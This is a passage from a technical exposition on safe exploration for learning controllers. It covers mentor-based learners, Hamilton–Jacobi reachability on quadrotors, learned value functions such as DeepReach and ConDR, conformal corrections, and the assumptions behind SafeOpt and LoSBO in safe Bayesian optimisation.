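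An agent that weighs expected gains against expected losses can stop exploring, as one of the paper's examples shows. One button always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially gives a 50 per cent chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown button at the first step is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent then never presses the button again, even though it may be missing rewards of 1. Stopping exploration limits the danger but doesn't remove it, because the agent still presses a button early on without knowing its effect.

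### Asking someone who knows

A learner can also get information about an untried command from a mentor, which could be a person or an existing controller. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to its mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability of handing over falls to zero.

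The mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, but people must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the accident they fear. Mentee's guarantee covers only long-run reward, so it doesn't rule out a failure along the way. Mentee is also an idealised design, because it weighs all computable environments against each other whenever it chooses its own action.

A simpler rule gets closer to zero failures. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm by Kosoy for systems with a finite number of states, which uses a command in a state only after seeing the mentor use it there. If the system has no randomness and the mentor never fails, the algorithm never fails either, because it only repeats steps that have already gone well. But a robot with continuous measurements almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to apply what the mentor did in one state to similar ones.

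Plaut and colleagues worked out when this is possible. In each round, their agent sees an input (a list of n numbers) and either picks an action or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees these probabilities. As the number of rounds T grows, the gap between the mentor's overall probability and the agent's should shrink to zero, and so should the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor.

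They assume "local generalisation", which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one:

| p(x, advice for x) − p(x, advice for x′) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe for input x, and L is a constant.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. In the counterexample, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range splits into equal sections, and the right action in one section is unrelated to the right action in the next. The wrong action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section.

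With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times gets advice on at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, so it picks the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

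The agent can succeed if it also knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. "Sufficiently simple" means that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are reasonably spread out. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of actions a class can produce. The algorithm puts a weight on each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

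Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the gap shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). With a single input number (n = 1), halving the first bound takes 8 times as many rounds, and halving the second takes 64 times as many. A quadrotor needs about 12 numbers to describe its position, orientation and motion. With n = 12, halving the bounds takes about 34 million and 10¹⁵ times as many rounds, respectively. The agent may do better than these bounds, but they guarantee little for a machine with many state variables.

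The mentor has to be almost always safe, because the agent's safety only approaches the mentor's. The comparison between them also uses the inputs that the agent encounters, so for the car, leaving the safe set has to count as the catastrophe. If only the collision counted, an agent could bring the car to within 20 m of the wall at 20 m/s, ask for help, and do no worse than a mentor who couldn't stop the car in time either.

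Even with a perfect mentor, the gap is generally above zero after any finite number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues also considered the case where every departure from the mentor's action is fatal. They proved that the agent can't avoid every mistake in this case while asking the mentor only rarely, even with a simple class of policies and spread-out inputs.

### One measurement is too few

Physical machines have some structure that slot machines lack, and it can reduce the data a learner needs to almost nothing. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study machines whose state x changes at the rate

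ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u

where f is the drift, meaning what the machine does without a command, and g(x)·u is the effect of the command u. The controller doesn't know f, except that it varies continuously. It does know a function φ that is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its boundary.

Suppose the machine is on the boundary and the controller has only one measurement, the current state. Whatever command u it chooses, some drift is strong enough to overcome the command and push the machine out. Ray and colleagues give one explicitly:

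f(x) = −∇φ(x) − g(x)·u

With this drift, φ changes at the rate −‖∇φ(x)‖², which is negative, so the machine leaves the region immediately. The single measurement doesn't rule out this drift, even if g is known exactly. This is the two-buildings argument again, with an unknown drift in place of the floor panel.

Any history before that moment, however short, changes the result. The controller can then calculate how fast the state was changing under the last command. Since the drift can't jump, any sudden change in that rate must come from a change in the command.

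One of their simulations used the system ẋ = 1.5x + u, in which the state x had to stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The original controller, u = −x, is too weak, so at x = 0.2 the state moves outwards at a rate of 0.1. If one unit of command is known to change this rate by one unit, a controller that has measured the rate can lower the command by 0.2, and the state then moves inwards at 0.1. The controller does not need the number 1.5. If the command's effect is known only to within a factor of five, the controller can lower the command by five times as much to ensure that the state moves inwards.

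In that simulation, their method kept the state within its limits from the start. At that point, five adaptive methods, some of which use barrier functions as they learn, still lacked the data to act safely.

The guarantee requires exact measurements, a drift without sudden jumps, and commands as large as necessary. A patch of ice under a car violates the second condition, and every real brake violates the third because its force is limited. The proof also assumes that the commands can push every state variable independently, which requires at least as many commands as state variables.

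Even a mass on a rail fails this test. Its state variables are position and speed, but a force directly changes only the speed. The position changes at a rate equal to the speed, whatever the force is at that moment. If the mass reaches the end of the rail while still moving outwards, no finite force can keep it from going over. It must start braking earlier, and how much earlier depends on how hard it can brake, so the learner still needs to know the braking limit.

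Ray and colleagues present a bicycle and a four-variable vehicle model as examples that meet their assumptions. Steering is the only command in each, so neither meets the condition as stated. They report no violations for the vehicle over 500 training episodes, but this is hard to reconcile with the published settings. All state variables start at zero, where the printed formula for φ gives about −98,500, so the vehicle starts far outside the region it is supposed to stay in. A version of the proof might work for machines with fewer commands if a command always affects φ directly, but the published theorem doesn't cover them.

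### Only some commands matter

A learner that starts with a reasonable controller may not need to know the whole boundary between safe and unsafe commands. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) assumes a nominal controller, which performs the task but isn't necessarily safe. A constraint determines which commands are allowed in each state, and the machine executes the allowed command closest to the nominal one.

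Suppose the car has to brake at 6 m/s² or more at some moment to stay in its safe set, but the nominal controller proposes 4. The right correction is 6, which is 2 away from the proposal. If the constraint wrongly allowed braking at 5, the car would brake at 5 and leave the safe set. If it wrongly allowed braking at 1, the car would still brake at 6, because 6 is closer to 4 than 1 is. The constraint therefore has to exclude the values from 2 up to, but not including, 6, but it can wrongly allow anything below 2.

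Massiani and colleagues define the critical set as the unsafe commands, in states that are still safe, that are at least as close to the nominal command as the best safe one. They prove that a constraint that allows the best safe commands produces the right controller in every safe state if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. A good nominal controller makes this set small, and one that never proposes an unsafe command makes it empty. If the nominal controller picks commands at random, every unsafe command in a safe state is critical.

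In a test on a simulated toy hovercraft with one state variable and one command, the learned constraint still excluded 43 per cent of the safe combinations of state and command after 20 episodes and 196 measurements. But the resulting commands differed from the best safe ones by only 2 per cent of the command range on average, and by 10 per cent at most.

The learner started with a cautious constraint and still failed four times, the last time in episode 15. It follows the nominal controller wherever its constraint allows, so when the constraint wrongly allows a critical command, the learner discovers the mistake by executing that command. To avoid those four failures, it would have needed a constraint that excluded the critical set before the first episode.

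## A quadrotor that learned without crashing: reachability analysis

The toy hovercraft failed four times because its constraint was still wrong when learning began. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, instead computed the constraint before the first flight. Their quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, had to learn to follow a changing target height in a room. In the hardest test, its controller started completely untrained. Within a minute the quadrotor was roughly following the target, and it never hit the floor or the ceiling.

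The prior knowledge was a crude model of vertical flight and a bound on the model's error. Fisac and colleagues computed a safe set from these using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats safety as a game against the worst possible disturbance.

### The game and its value

The model has two state variables, the height h and the vertical speed v. The height changes at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate

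k₁u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(h, v)

in m/s². The command u sets the thrust between 0 and 1, and the researchers found k₁ and k₀ by running the motors with the quadrotor on a scale. The disturbance d stands for everything the model leaves out. The failure set contains all heights below 0 m or above 2.8 m, so the present margin is

l(x) = the smaller of h and 2.8 − h.

The analysis assumes an opponent who picks d at every moment, within the stated limits, to cause a crash, while the controller picks u to prevent one. A flight's score is the smallest margin that occurs during it, and the value V(x) is the score when both sides play perfectly from state x.

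A computer can work out V backwards. At the last moment of the game, the value is just the present margin. One step earlier it is

V(x, k) = min [ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state, k + 1) ]

because the score can't be better than the margin now, or better than what the controller can secure from the next state. Fisac and colleagues solved the continuous-time version, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

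min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Here f is the rate of change of the state and ∇V is the slope of V. Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the first is zero, the worst moment of the flight is now, and if the second is zero, it may still be ahead and V stays constant under perfect play. As the final time T moves further away, the values inside the safe set converge to values that don't depend on time, so the result covers flights of any length.

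Suppose, as an invented example, that full thrust accelerates the quadrotor upwards at 5 m/s² and the disturbance d can reduce that by up to 1.5 m/s². Under the worst disturbance, the quadrotor can stop a descent at speed v within v²/(2 × 3.5) metres. If it is 1 m above the floor and sinking at 2 m/s, it can stop 0.43 m above the floor, so V = 0.43. At 0.5 m and the same speed, V = −0.07.

If V is positive, the controller can avoid a crash whatever the opponent does; if V is negative, the opponent can force one, although a real disturbance may not. With no disturbance (d = 0), for example, the quadrotor at 0.5 m would stop in 0.4 m, without hitting the floor. The states with V = 0 form the edge of the safe set, which at 2 m/s lies 0.57 m above the floor. For the car in front of the wall, V is the spare distance d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall.

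### When the safety controller takes over

The learner has full control while V(x) > 0. Otherwise the quadrotor executes the safe command, which is the u that makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, against the worst-case d. Near the floor, this command is full thrust. A milder command would often keep V from falling, but Fisac and colleagues chose the strongest response because the model might be wrong.

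This rule works with any learning algorithm, since a continuous flight path can't leave the safe set without crossing its edge. In the invented example, a quadrotor that drops from 1.5 m with its motors off reaches the edge at 1.1 m, falling at 2.8 m/s. Full thrust then stops it at the floor in the worst case, or about 0.33 m above it without a disturbance. The proof assumes the controller always has the exact state and reacts immediately, but in the laboratory a motion-capture system measured the state, and a computer could react only at intervals.

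The designer can set the limits on d, or the system can learn them from flight data. To learn them, the system subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. This statistical model gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every state. Fisac and colleagues used the 95 per cent interval at each state as the limits on d. Narrower limits make the safe set larger and give the learner more freedom, but the real disturbance is then more likely to exceed them.

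New measurements may contradict the range before the computer has recalculated V. Fisac and colleagues proved that the range doesn't have to be right everywhere. The contours of V are like height lines on a map. Suppose the quadrotor is at V = 0.4. If the range is correct at every state on just one contour between 0 and 0.4, say V = 0.2, the safe command can keep the quadrotor from ever crossing that contour.

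Ideally, the safety controller would take over once the probability that such a contour exists falls below a threshold. That requires computing a joint probability over many states, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points. The flights therefore used a local check, which takes less computation because it uses only the probability that the range contains the disturbance at the current state. If this probability drops too low, the safety controller takes over, even if the quadrotor is deep inside the computed safe set. The local check guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at that moment, and Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic.

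### Three flights

In the first test, a Pelican quadrotor began in mid-air with all the learner's weights at zero and a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s². The target height jumped between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The learner first let the quadrotor fall. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the safety controller applied full thrust, and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor.

For a while it hovered near the edge, with control switching rapidly between the learner and the safety controller. This slowed the learning, because flight data recorded during an override contain little information about how the learner's own commands would have worked. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed away, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target. The safety controller then took over only during fast descents.

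The second test started from hand-tuned weights and let the system revise its disturbance range. The system collected 10 seconds of data, spent about 2 seconds recalculating and switched to a new safe set. That set was too large because 10 seconds of data had given a poor estimate. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the limits of the new range, and the local check repeatedly kept it from descending. A range based on 20 seconds of data produced a set between the first two in size, and the quadrotor resumed its task. It never left the test's final safe set, even before the computer had calculated that set.

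In the third test, a lighter Hummingbird quadrotor followed a slow wave with a range of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, aimed sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor's other controllers worked harder to keep it level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model didn't include. The quadrotor hit the floor several times without the local check, but when the check was on, the system detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

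The quadrotor crashed after the assumption behind its worst-case guarantee had stopped being true. The flight without crashes depended on a heuristic that nobody had proved sufficient for that situation, and a single comparison can't show how often the heuristic would fail with other fans or in other rooms.

### A worst-case proof inside a probability

The game itself involves no probability. If the disturbance always stays within its range, the safe command keeps the quadrotor off the floor, however badly the learner performs. In the first flight the researchers chose the range themselves, ±1.5 m/s², so the guarantee was worst-case and depended on that range being right.

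When the range of disturbances is estimated from data, we can be only as confident in the guarantee as we are in the range. Schoellig and colleagues list two kinds of guarantee for Gaussian processes, which are probabilistic constraint satisfaction and worst-case safety based on confidence regions. The 95 per cent probability applies to each state separately and doesn't cover all states together, just as the limit on the car's risk applies only to each step. A disturbance outside the range may also push the quadrotor away from the floor, so the remaining 5 per cent isn't the chance of a crash.

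### From two state variables to twelve

The computer stores V at the points of a grid that covers all states. With 100 points per state variable, two variables need 10,000 values, three need a million and six need 10¹². The 12 variables of a freely flying quadrotor (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation) need 10²⁴. At 8 bytes per value, that is 8 megabytes for three variables, 8 terabytes for six and 8 trillion terabytes for 12.

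A faster computer hardly helps, since each additional variable multiplies the work by 100. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put the practical limit of grid methods at five variables. Other researchers had reached seven with a very coarse grid, but numerical errors built up quickly. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that both reachability analysis and Gaussian processes scale poorly and deliberately chose examples with few variables.

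The quadrotor could fly with a two-variable model because an on-board controller kept it level, and the disturbance range had to cover any remaining error. In the invented example, full thrust produces 14.8 m/s² before gravity. If the quadrotor tilts by 30 degrees, 87 per cent of this acts upwards, and the loss of 2.0 m/s² exceeds the 1.5 m/s² that the disturbance range allows.

### Splitting the machine into parts

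If a machine with six variables can be split into two parts with three each, two grids of a million points replace one of 10¹². The guarantee still holds if the parts evolve independently and the failure set splits the same way. If the parts affect each other, the designer can treat the influence of one on the other as a disturbance. The guarantee then holds as long as the assumed range of disturbances covers that influence, but a wider range means a smaller safe set.

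Splitting a problem carelessly can make an unsafe state look safe. Bansal and Tomlin give an example with three aircraft, one pursuing the other two. The usual shortcut is to analyse each pair separately and combine the unsafe states. But an aircraft turning away from the pursuer may fly into the third one. In their nine-variable analysis, the pursuer could force a collision from some positions that every pairwise analysis had classed as safe.

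### Learned value functions

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training doesn't require the correct values of V. It samples about 65,000 random states at a time and adjusts the network until its output approximately satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation at those states. It starts at the final time, where V equals l, and gradually works backwards.

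Bansal and Tomlin first tried a three-variable chase between two aircraft, for which a nearly exact solution exists. The network put 0.43 per cent of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Training took 16 hours with three variables, 20 with nine and 25 with ten, so adding variables no longer caused a steep rise in computing time. They don't expect the method to solve the problem of dimension in general, and they suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simple underlying structure. The two-aircraft analysis looked only one second ahead, so it doesn't cover unlimited time.

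Later methods handle far more variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables. DeepReach needs an accurate slope of V to choose commands, and slopes are hard to learn. Feng and colleagues instead try each command at its upper and lower limits and compare the estimated values of the resulting next states. They also trained a safety filter for a racing car with more than 16,000 sensor inputs, and it avoided collisions on a physical radio-controlled car.

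But the proof for the quadrotor requires the equation to hold at every state along the boundary, and training only makes the error small at sampled states. Bansal and Tomlin concede that the inevitable prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. Repeating the training may not reveal these errors. *Contract2Reach* (2026) examines an extension called MPC-DeepReach on a quadrotor with 13 variables. Changing the learning rate moved the safe area by less than one percentage point, but at every learning rate the method found only two of the four curves that make up the reference boundary on one slice.

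### Making the errors fall on the safe side

An error that makes the safe set too small reduces performance, while one that makes it too large can cause a crash. DeepReach penalises both equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the estimate of V tends to be too low.

Their network can only subtract from the present margin l, so its estimate can never exceed l. The other part of the equation can't be built into the network, so training pushes it past the correct value by a safety margin ε. An additional penalty keeps the network from meeting this condition by classifying every state as unsafe, as it did when the researchers removed that penalty and its companion. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted problem never exceeds the true V and falls below it by at most ε times the remaining time. The trained network only approximates that solution,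 so the theorem doesn't cover the network.

In the six-variable version of the aircraft chase, ConDR misclassified 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23 per cent for DeepReach and 1.96 per cent for MADR, a 2025 extension of DeepReach. Givens and colleagues then used each network as a safety filter in simulation. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision when started from states that nobody had verified as safe.

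| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 18.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Quadrotor and a cylinder | 13 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

(The quadrotor has 13 variables here because the model describes its orientation with four numbers.) Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable from the start. For the two aircraft, though, Givens and colleagues could pick starting states they had verified as safe. ConDR had no collisions in 2,000 runs with three variables and a pursuer that always turned towards its target. With six variables and a more dangerous pursuer, it collided in 7.8 per cent of runs, compared with 9.8 per cent for DeepReach and 16 per cent without a filter.

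That is a lot for a network that misjudged only 0.06 per cent of unsafe states. One likely reason is that the safe command depends on the slope of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right. A dangerous opponent also drives the aircraft towards the boundary, where errors matter most.

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports much better results from a method that also trains for conservative estimates. In simulations with spherical obstacles, a ten-variable quadrotor collided in 0.004 per cent (one in 25,000) to 0.16 per cent of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0.10 to 13.2 per cent for DeepReach networks trained separately for each scene. The method found 99.5 per cent of the reference safe set among sparse obstacles but only 79 per cent among dense ones.

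### Correcting the errors statistically

Another approach measures the network's errors after training and moves the boundary to compensate. Suppose the network violates the equation by at most δ at every state and the analysis looks T seconds ahead. Treating every state with an estimate of δT or less as unsafe then restores the guarantee. Nobody can check every state, so researchers estimate δ from a sample with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a limit on new ones without assuming a particular distribution.

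Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time, ranked the violations from smallest to largest, and set δ to the 198,137th. This gives 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of combinations drawn in the same way have a violation no larger than δ. For the 13-variable quadrotor, δ was 0.158 with ConDR and 0.231 with DeepReach, so ConDR needed a smaller correction.

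The remaining 1 per cent can have errors of any size and may lie exactly where the quadrotor flies. The sample covers the state space evenly, but a real flight follows a path that depends on the controller and the disturbance, so Givens and colleagues don't present the corrected set as a formal certificate.

Errors measured before a flight may also change during it. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the correction while the machine is running. Their method, adaptive conformal filtering, predicts how safe the next command is and compares this with a new estimate once the next camera image arrives. If the predictions have overestimated safety, the filter increases its safety margin and switches to a learned backup controller sooner. After a run of good predictions, it reduces the margin again.

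The designer chooses a target error rate α. After each step, the filter updates its working rate by

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + λ(α − errorₖ)

where the error is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current allowance and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The long-run share of errors then approaches α, even if conditions change. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in their first experiment, and a working rate that also starts at 0.2, the theorem permits up to 217 errors in 1,000 steps.

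Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard one. It allows errors, and it relies on comparing the network's predictions with the same network's later estimates. If the network doesn't recognise an obstacle, the predictions and estimates can match even as the car drives into the obstacle.

Huriot and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and counted steps on which the learned value was too low, rather than collisions. In a driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, this happened on 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. The average number of goals reached fell from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive filter. Setting α to zero wouldn't guarantee zero failures. If the working rate also started at zero, the filter would use the learned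 backup controller at every step, and they don't certify that controller as safe.

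## Exploring with Gaussian processes: guarantees that hold with high probability

The reachability quadrotor used a Gaussian process only to estimate disturbances. Engineers can also use one to decide which settings a machine may safely try next, even without a model of the machine. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned a real quadrotor's controller this way in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*.

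### Thirty flights, two gains

The quadrotor was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and on each flight it had five seconds to move one metre along a line. Its controller set the desired pitch angle to

u = k₁ · (position error) + k₂ · (speed)

The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the quadrotor reacts. Each flight tested one pair and produced one score, which was higher for smaller errors and less control effort. The researchers allowed 10,000 pairs and deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. They already knew one pair with which the quadrotor flew stably but badly.

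Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to find good settings in few trials. The usual version would have first tested the most uncertain pair of gains, k₁ = k₂ = 0.1, which makes the quadrotor unstable. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead modified SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015. SafeOpt tests a setting only if its score is very likely to stay above a threshold. The modified version first tried gains close to the initial pair, then spread out, and finally refined the best ones. None of the 30 flights scored below the threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth.

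"Safe" here meant scoring above a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues argued that an unstable quadrotor would score much worse over five seconds, so they used a low score as a proxy for a crash. The threshold had to be slightly below the initial pair's score, or the algorithm couldn't have certified any neighbouring pair, but the printed formula puts it slightly above, apparently by mistake. Thirty flights is also a small sample. If every flight had the same chance of failure, 30 successes would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of up to 9.5 per cent.

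### How the certified range grows

A Gaussian process predicts the result at an untried setting from the results at similar settings. For each setting a, it gives an estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which serves as an error bar. The error bar is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. How fast it grows depends on the kernel k(a, a′), a function that expresses how closely the results at two settings are related.

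As an invented example, take a drone with a single dial that starts at 0. Higher settings make it fly faster, and the result of a flight is its safety margin, the smallest distance to a wall. The kernel is exp(−(a − a′)²/200), so settings 10 apart are still fairly similar. Before any flight, the model expects a margin of 0 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. Suppose the measurements are exact and the first flight, at setting 0, has a margin of 2.0 m. Then

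μ(a) = 2.0 · k(a, 0) and σ(a) = √(1 − k(a, 0)²)

SafeOpt certifies a setting if the lower end of its error bar, μ(a) − βσ(a), is at least zero. A larger β makes the algorithm more cautious, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2. The dial then goes up as follows.

| Setting flown | Measured margin | Highest setting now certified | Estimate there | Standard deviation there | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
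| 0 | 2.0 m | 8 | 1.45 m | 0.69 m | 0.08 m |
| 8 | 1.5 m | 13 | 0.92 m | 0.36 m | 0.20 m |
| 13 | 0.7 m | 16 | 0.26 m | 0.12 m | 0.03 m |

SafeOpt tests the certified setting with the widest error bar among those that might be the best or might enlarge the certified range. In this example, that is always the highest certified setting. The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks.

### What the error bars assume

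A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), proves that with high probability every setting the algorithm tests is safe. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- At least one setting is known to be safe.
- The kernel is right, which means that the unknown function belongs to the family of functions that the kernel generates (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space).
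- The designer knows a number B that is at least as large as the function's norm in that family. The norm measures how complicated the function is, and it increases with the function's height and with how sharply it bends.
- The designer knows a noise level R such that large measurement errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation R.

Under these assumptions, the true function f satisfies

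| f(a) − μ(a) | ≤ β · σ(a)

for all settings and all flights together, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the Gaussian process also uses R as its noise level, a suitable factor is

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/R²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Here K is the table of kernel values between tested settings and I is the identity matrix. The determinant increases as the flights cover more varied settings. The bound holds for any function whose norm is at most B, even one chosen by an adversary, so the function doesn't have to be random.

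A wrong kernel can be dangerous. If results on the dial were actually related over only half the distance the kernel assumes, the correct calculation after the first flight would certify settings only up to 4, but the drone would test 8 next.

The limit B is harder to justify, because flights can't confirm it. The simplest curve through the first two measurements has a norm of 2.00, and adding the third raises this to 2.09. More measurements can only raise this figure, and the true norm may be far higher. A curve with a norm of about 17 matches the first two measurements exactly and still drops to zero at setting 4, halfway between them. Only the assumed B excludes such a curve. A flight at setting 4 would show whether the true curve drops there, but not whether it drops in the remaining gaps. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) states that, in general,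 finite data yield only an underestimate of the norm.

With exact measurements, β = B is enough, so choosing β = 2 for the dial meant assuming a norm of at most 2. The third flight disproves that assumption.

### The gap between the proof and the software

With δ = 0.01, the formula for β gives more than 3 before adding B. The quadrotor flights used 2, and other researchers fixed β at 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proven value. They point out that the safety guarantee does not hold without one.

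They measured the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions of one variable, all with a norm of 10. With β fixed at 2, SafeOpt tested an unsafe setting in 4 per cent of runs on average, and in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. With β set by the proven formula and the correct norm, no runs were unsafe. But when they entered a norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although δ was 0.01.

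A wrong kernel also caused failures. When the Gaussian process assumed that results were related over four times the true distance, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe. (The paper also gives 12.57 per cent as the share over all functions, which can't be higher than the share on the worst one.)

Entering a very high norm to be safe makes the error bars so wide that the algorithm often can't start. With B = 10, it would certify dial settings only up to 1 after the first flight. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a machine.

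Their solution, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. The designer states a limit L on how fast the result can change with the setting (a Lipschitz constant) and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring y at setting a, LoSBO certifies every setting a′ with

y − E − L · |a − a′| ≥ safety threshold

If the drone's margin changes by at most 0.2 m per step of the dial and the measurement error is at most 0.1 m, a measured margin of 2.0 m certifies settings up to 9. The proof is a few lines long and involves no probability. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test, so a poor kernel can slow the search down but can't make it unsafe.

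| Method (true norm 10) | Could not start, % of runs | Unsafe runs, average % | Unsafe runs on worst function, % | Final performance, % of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

LoSBO had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent. The zero in its row follows from the theorem and doesn't show whether engineers can find L. Estimating L from trials doesn't help, since those trials would already have to be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physics or a very accurate simulation. An engineer can at least judge a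 statement like "at most 0.2 m per step", but can hardly judge a norm.

The problem was still open in 2026. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data, with statistical guarantees on the estimate, and reports tests on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows more kinds of noise but still takes the norm as known. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), the guarantees still depend on a known or estimated norm limit and the correct kernel, and finding an upper limit for L isn't trivial either. The review reports one practical use of LoSBO's approach, in tuning a car's steering controller.

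### Why a tiny probability is still not zero

Lowering δ widens the error bars surprisingly little, so the algorithm can often still explore. The term √(2 ln(1/δ)) is 3.0 for a δ of one in a hundred, 5.3 for one in a million and 7.4 for one in a trillion. At δ = 0, however, the logarithm makes the error bars infinite, so SafeOpt can't certify any setting beyond the ones known to be safe at the start.

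These guarantees hold only with high probability because measurements are noisy. If the errors follow a bell curve, all of them so far could always have been large enough to make a dangerous setting look safe. More flights make this less likely, but no finite number rules it out. LoSBO can guarantee zero failures because it assumes that no error exceeds E.

δ also covers only this kind of bad luck. It doesn't include the chance that B, the kernel or the noise level is wrong. The overall guarantee is therefore

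probability of an unsafe test ≤ δ + probability that an assumption is false

If an engineer is 99 per cent sure of the assumptions, reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a trillion lowers the upper limit on the probability of failure only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent. Lowering it much further requires better evidence for the assumptions.

### From settings to dynamics

SafeOpt treats a whole flight as one trial and requires the machine to return to its starting point before the next. Because it works on a grid, it becomes impractical with more than about three settings. A learner that models the dynamics can use the measurements from every time step, but it also has to be safe at each one.

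If a controller is allowed a small risk at every step, the risks add up over a long run, as they did for the car. Lew and colleagues instead allow a single risk for the whole run. Their robot has unknown properties, such as the mass of a payload, that stay fixed during a run. The method keeps a set of possible values that contains the true ones throughout the run with probability 1 − δ. Every plan must be safe for every value in the set, so if the set contains the true values, no step can fail, however long the run lasts.

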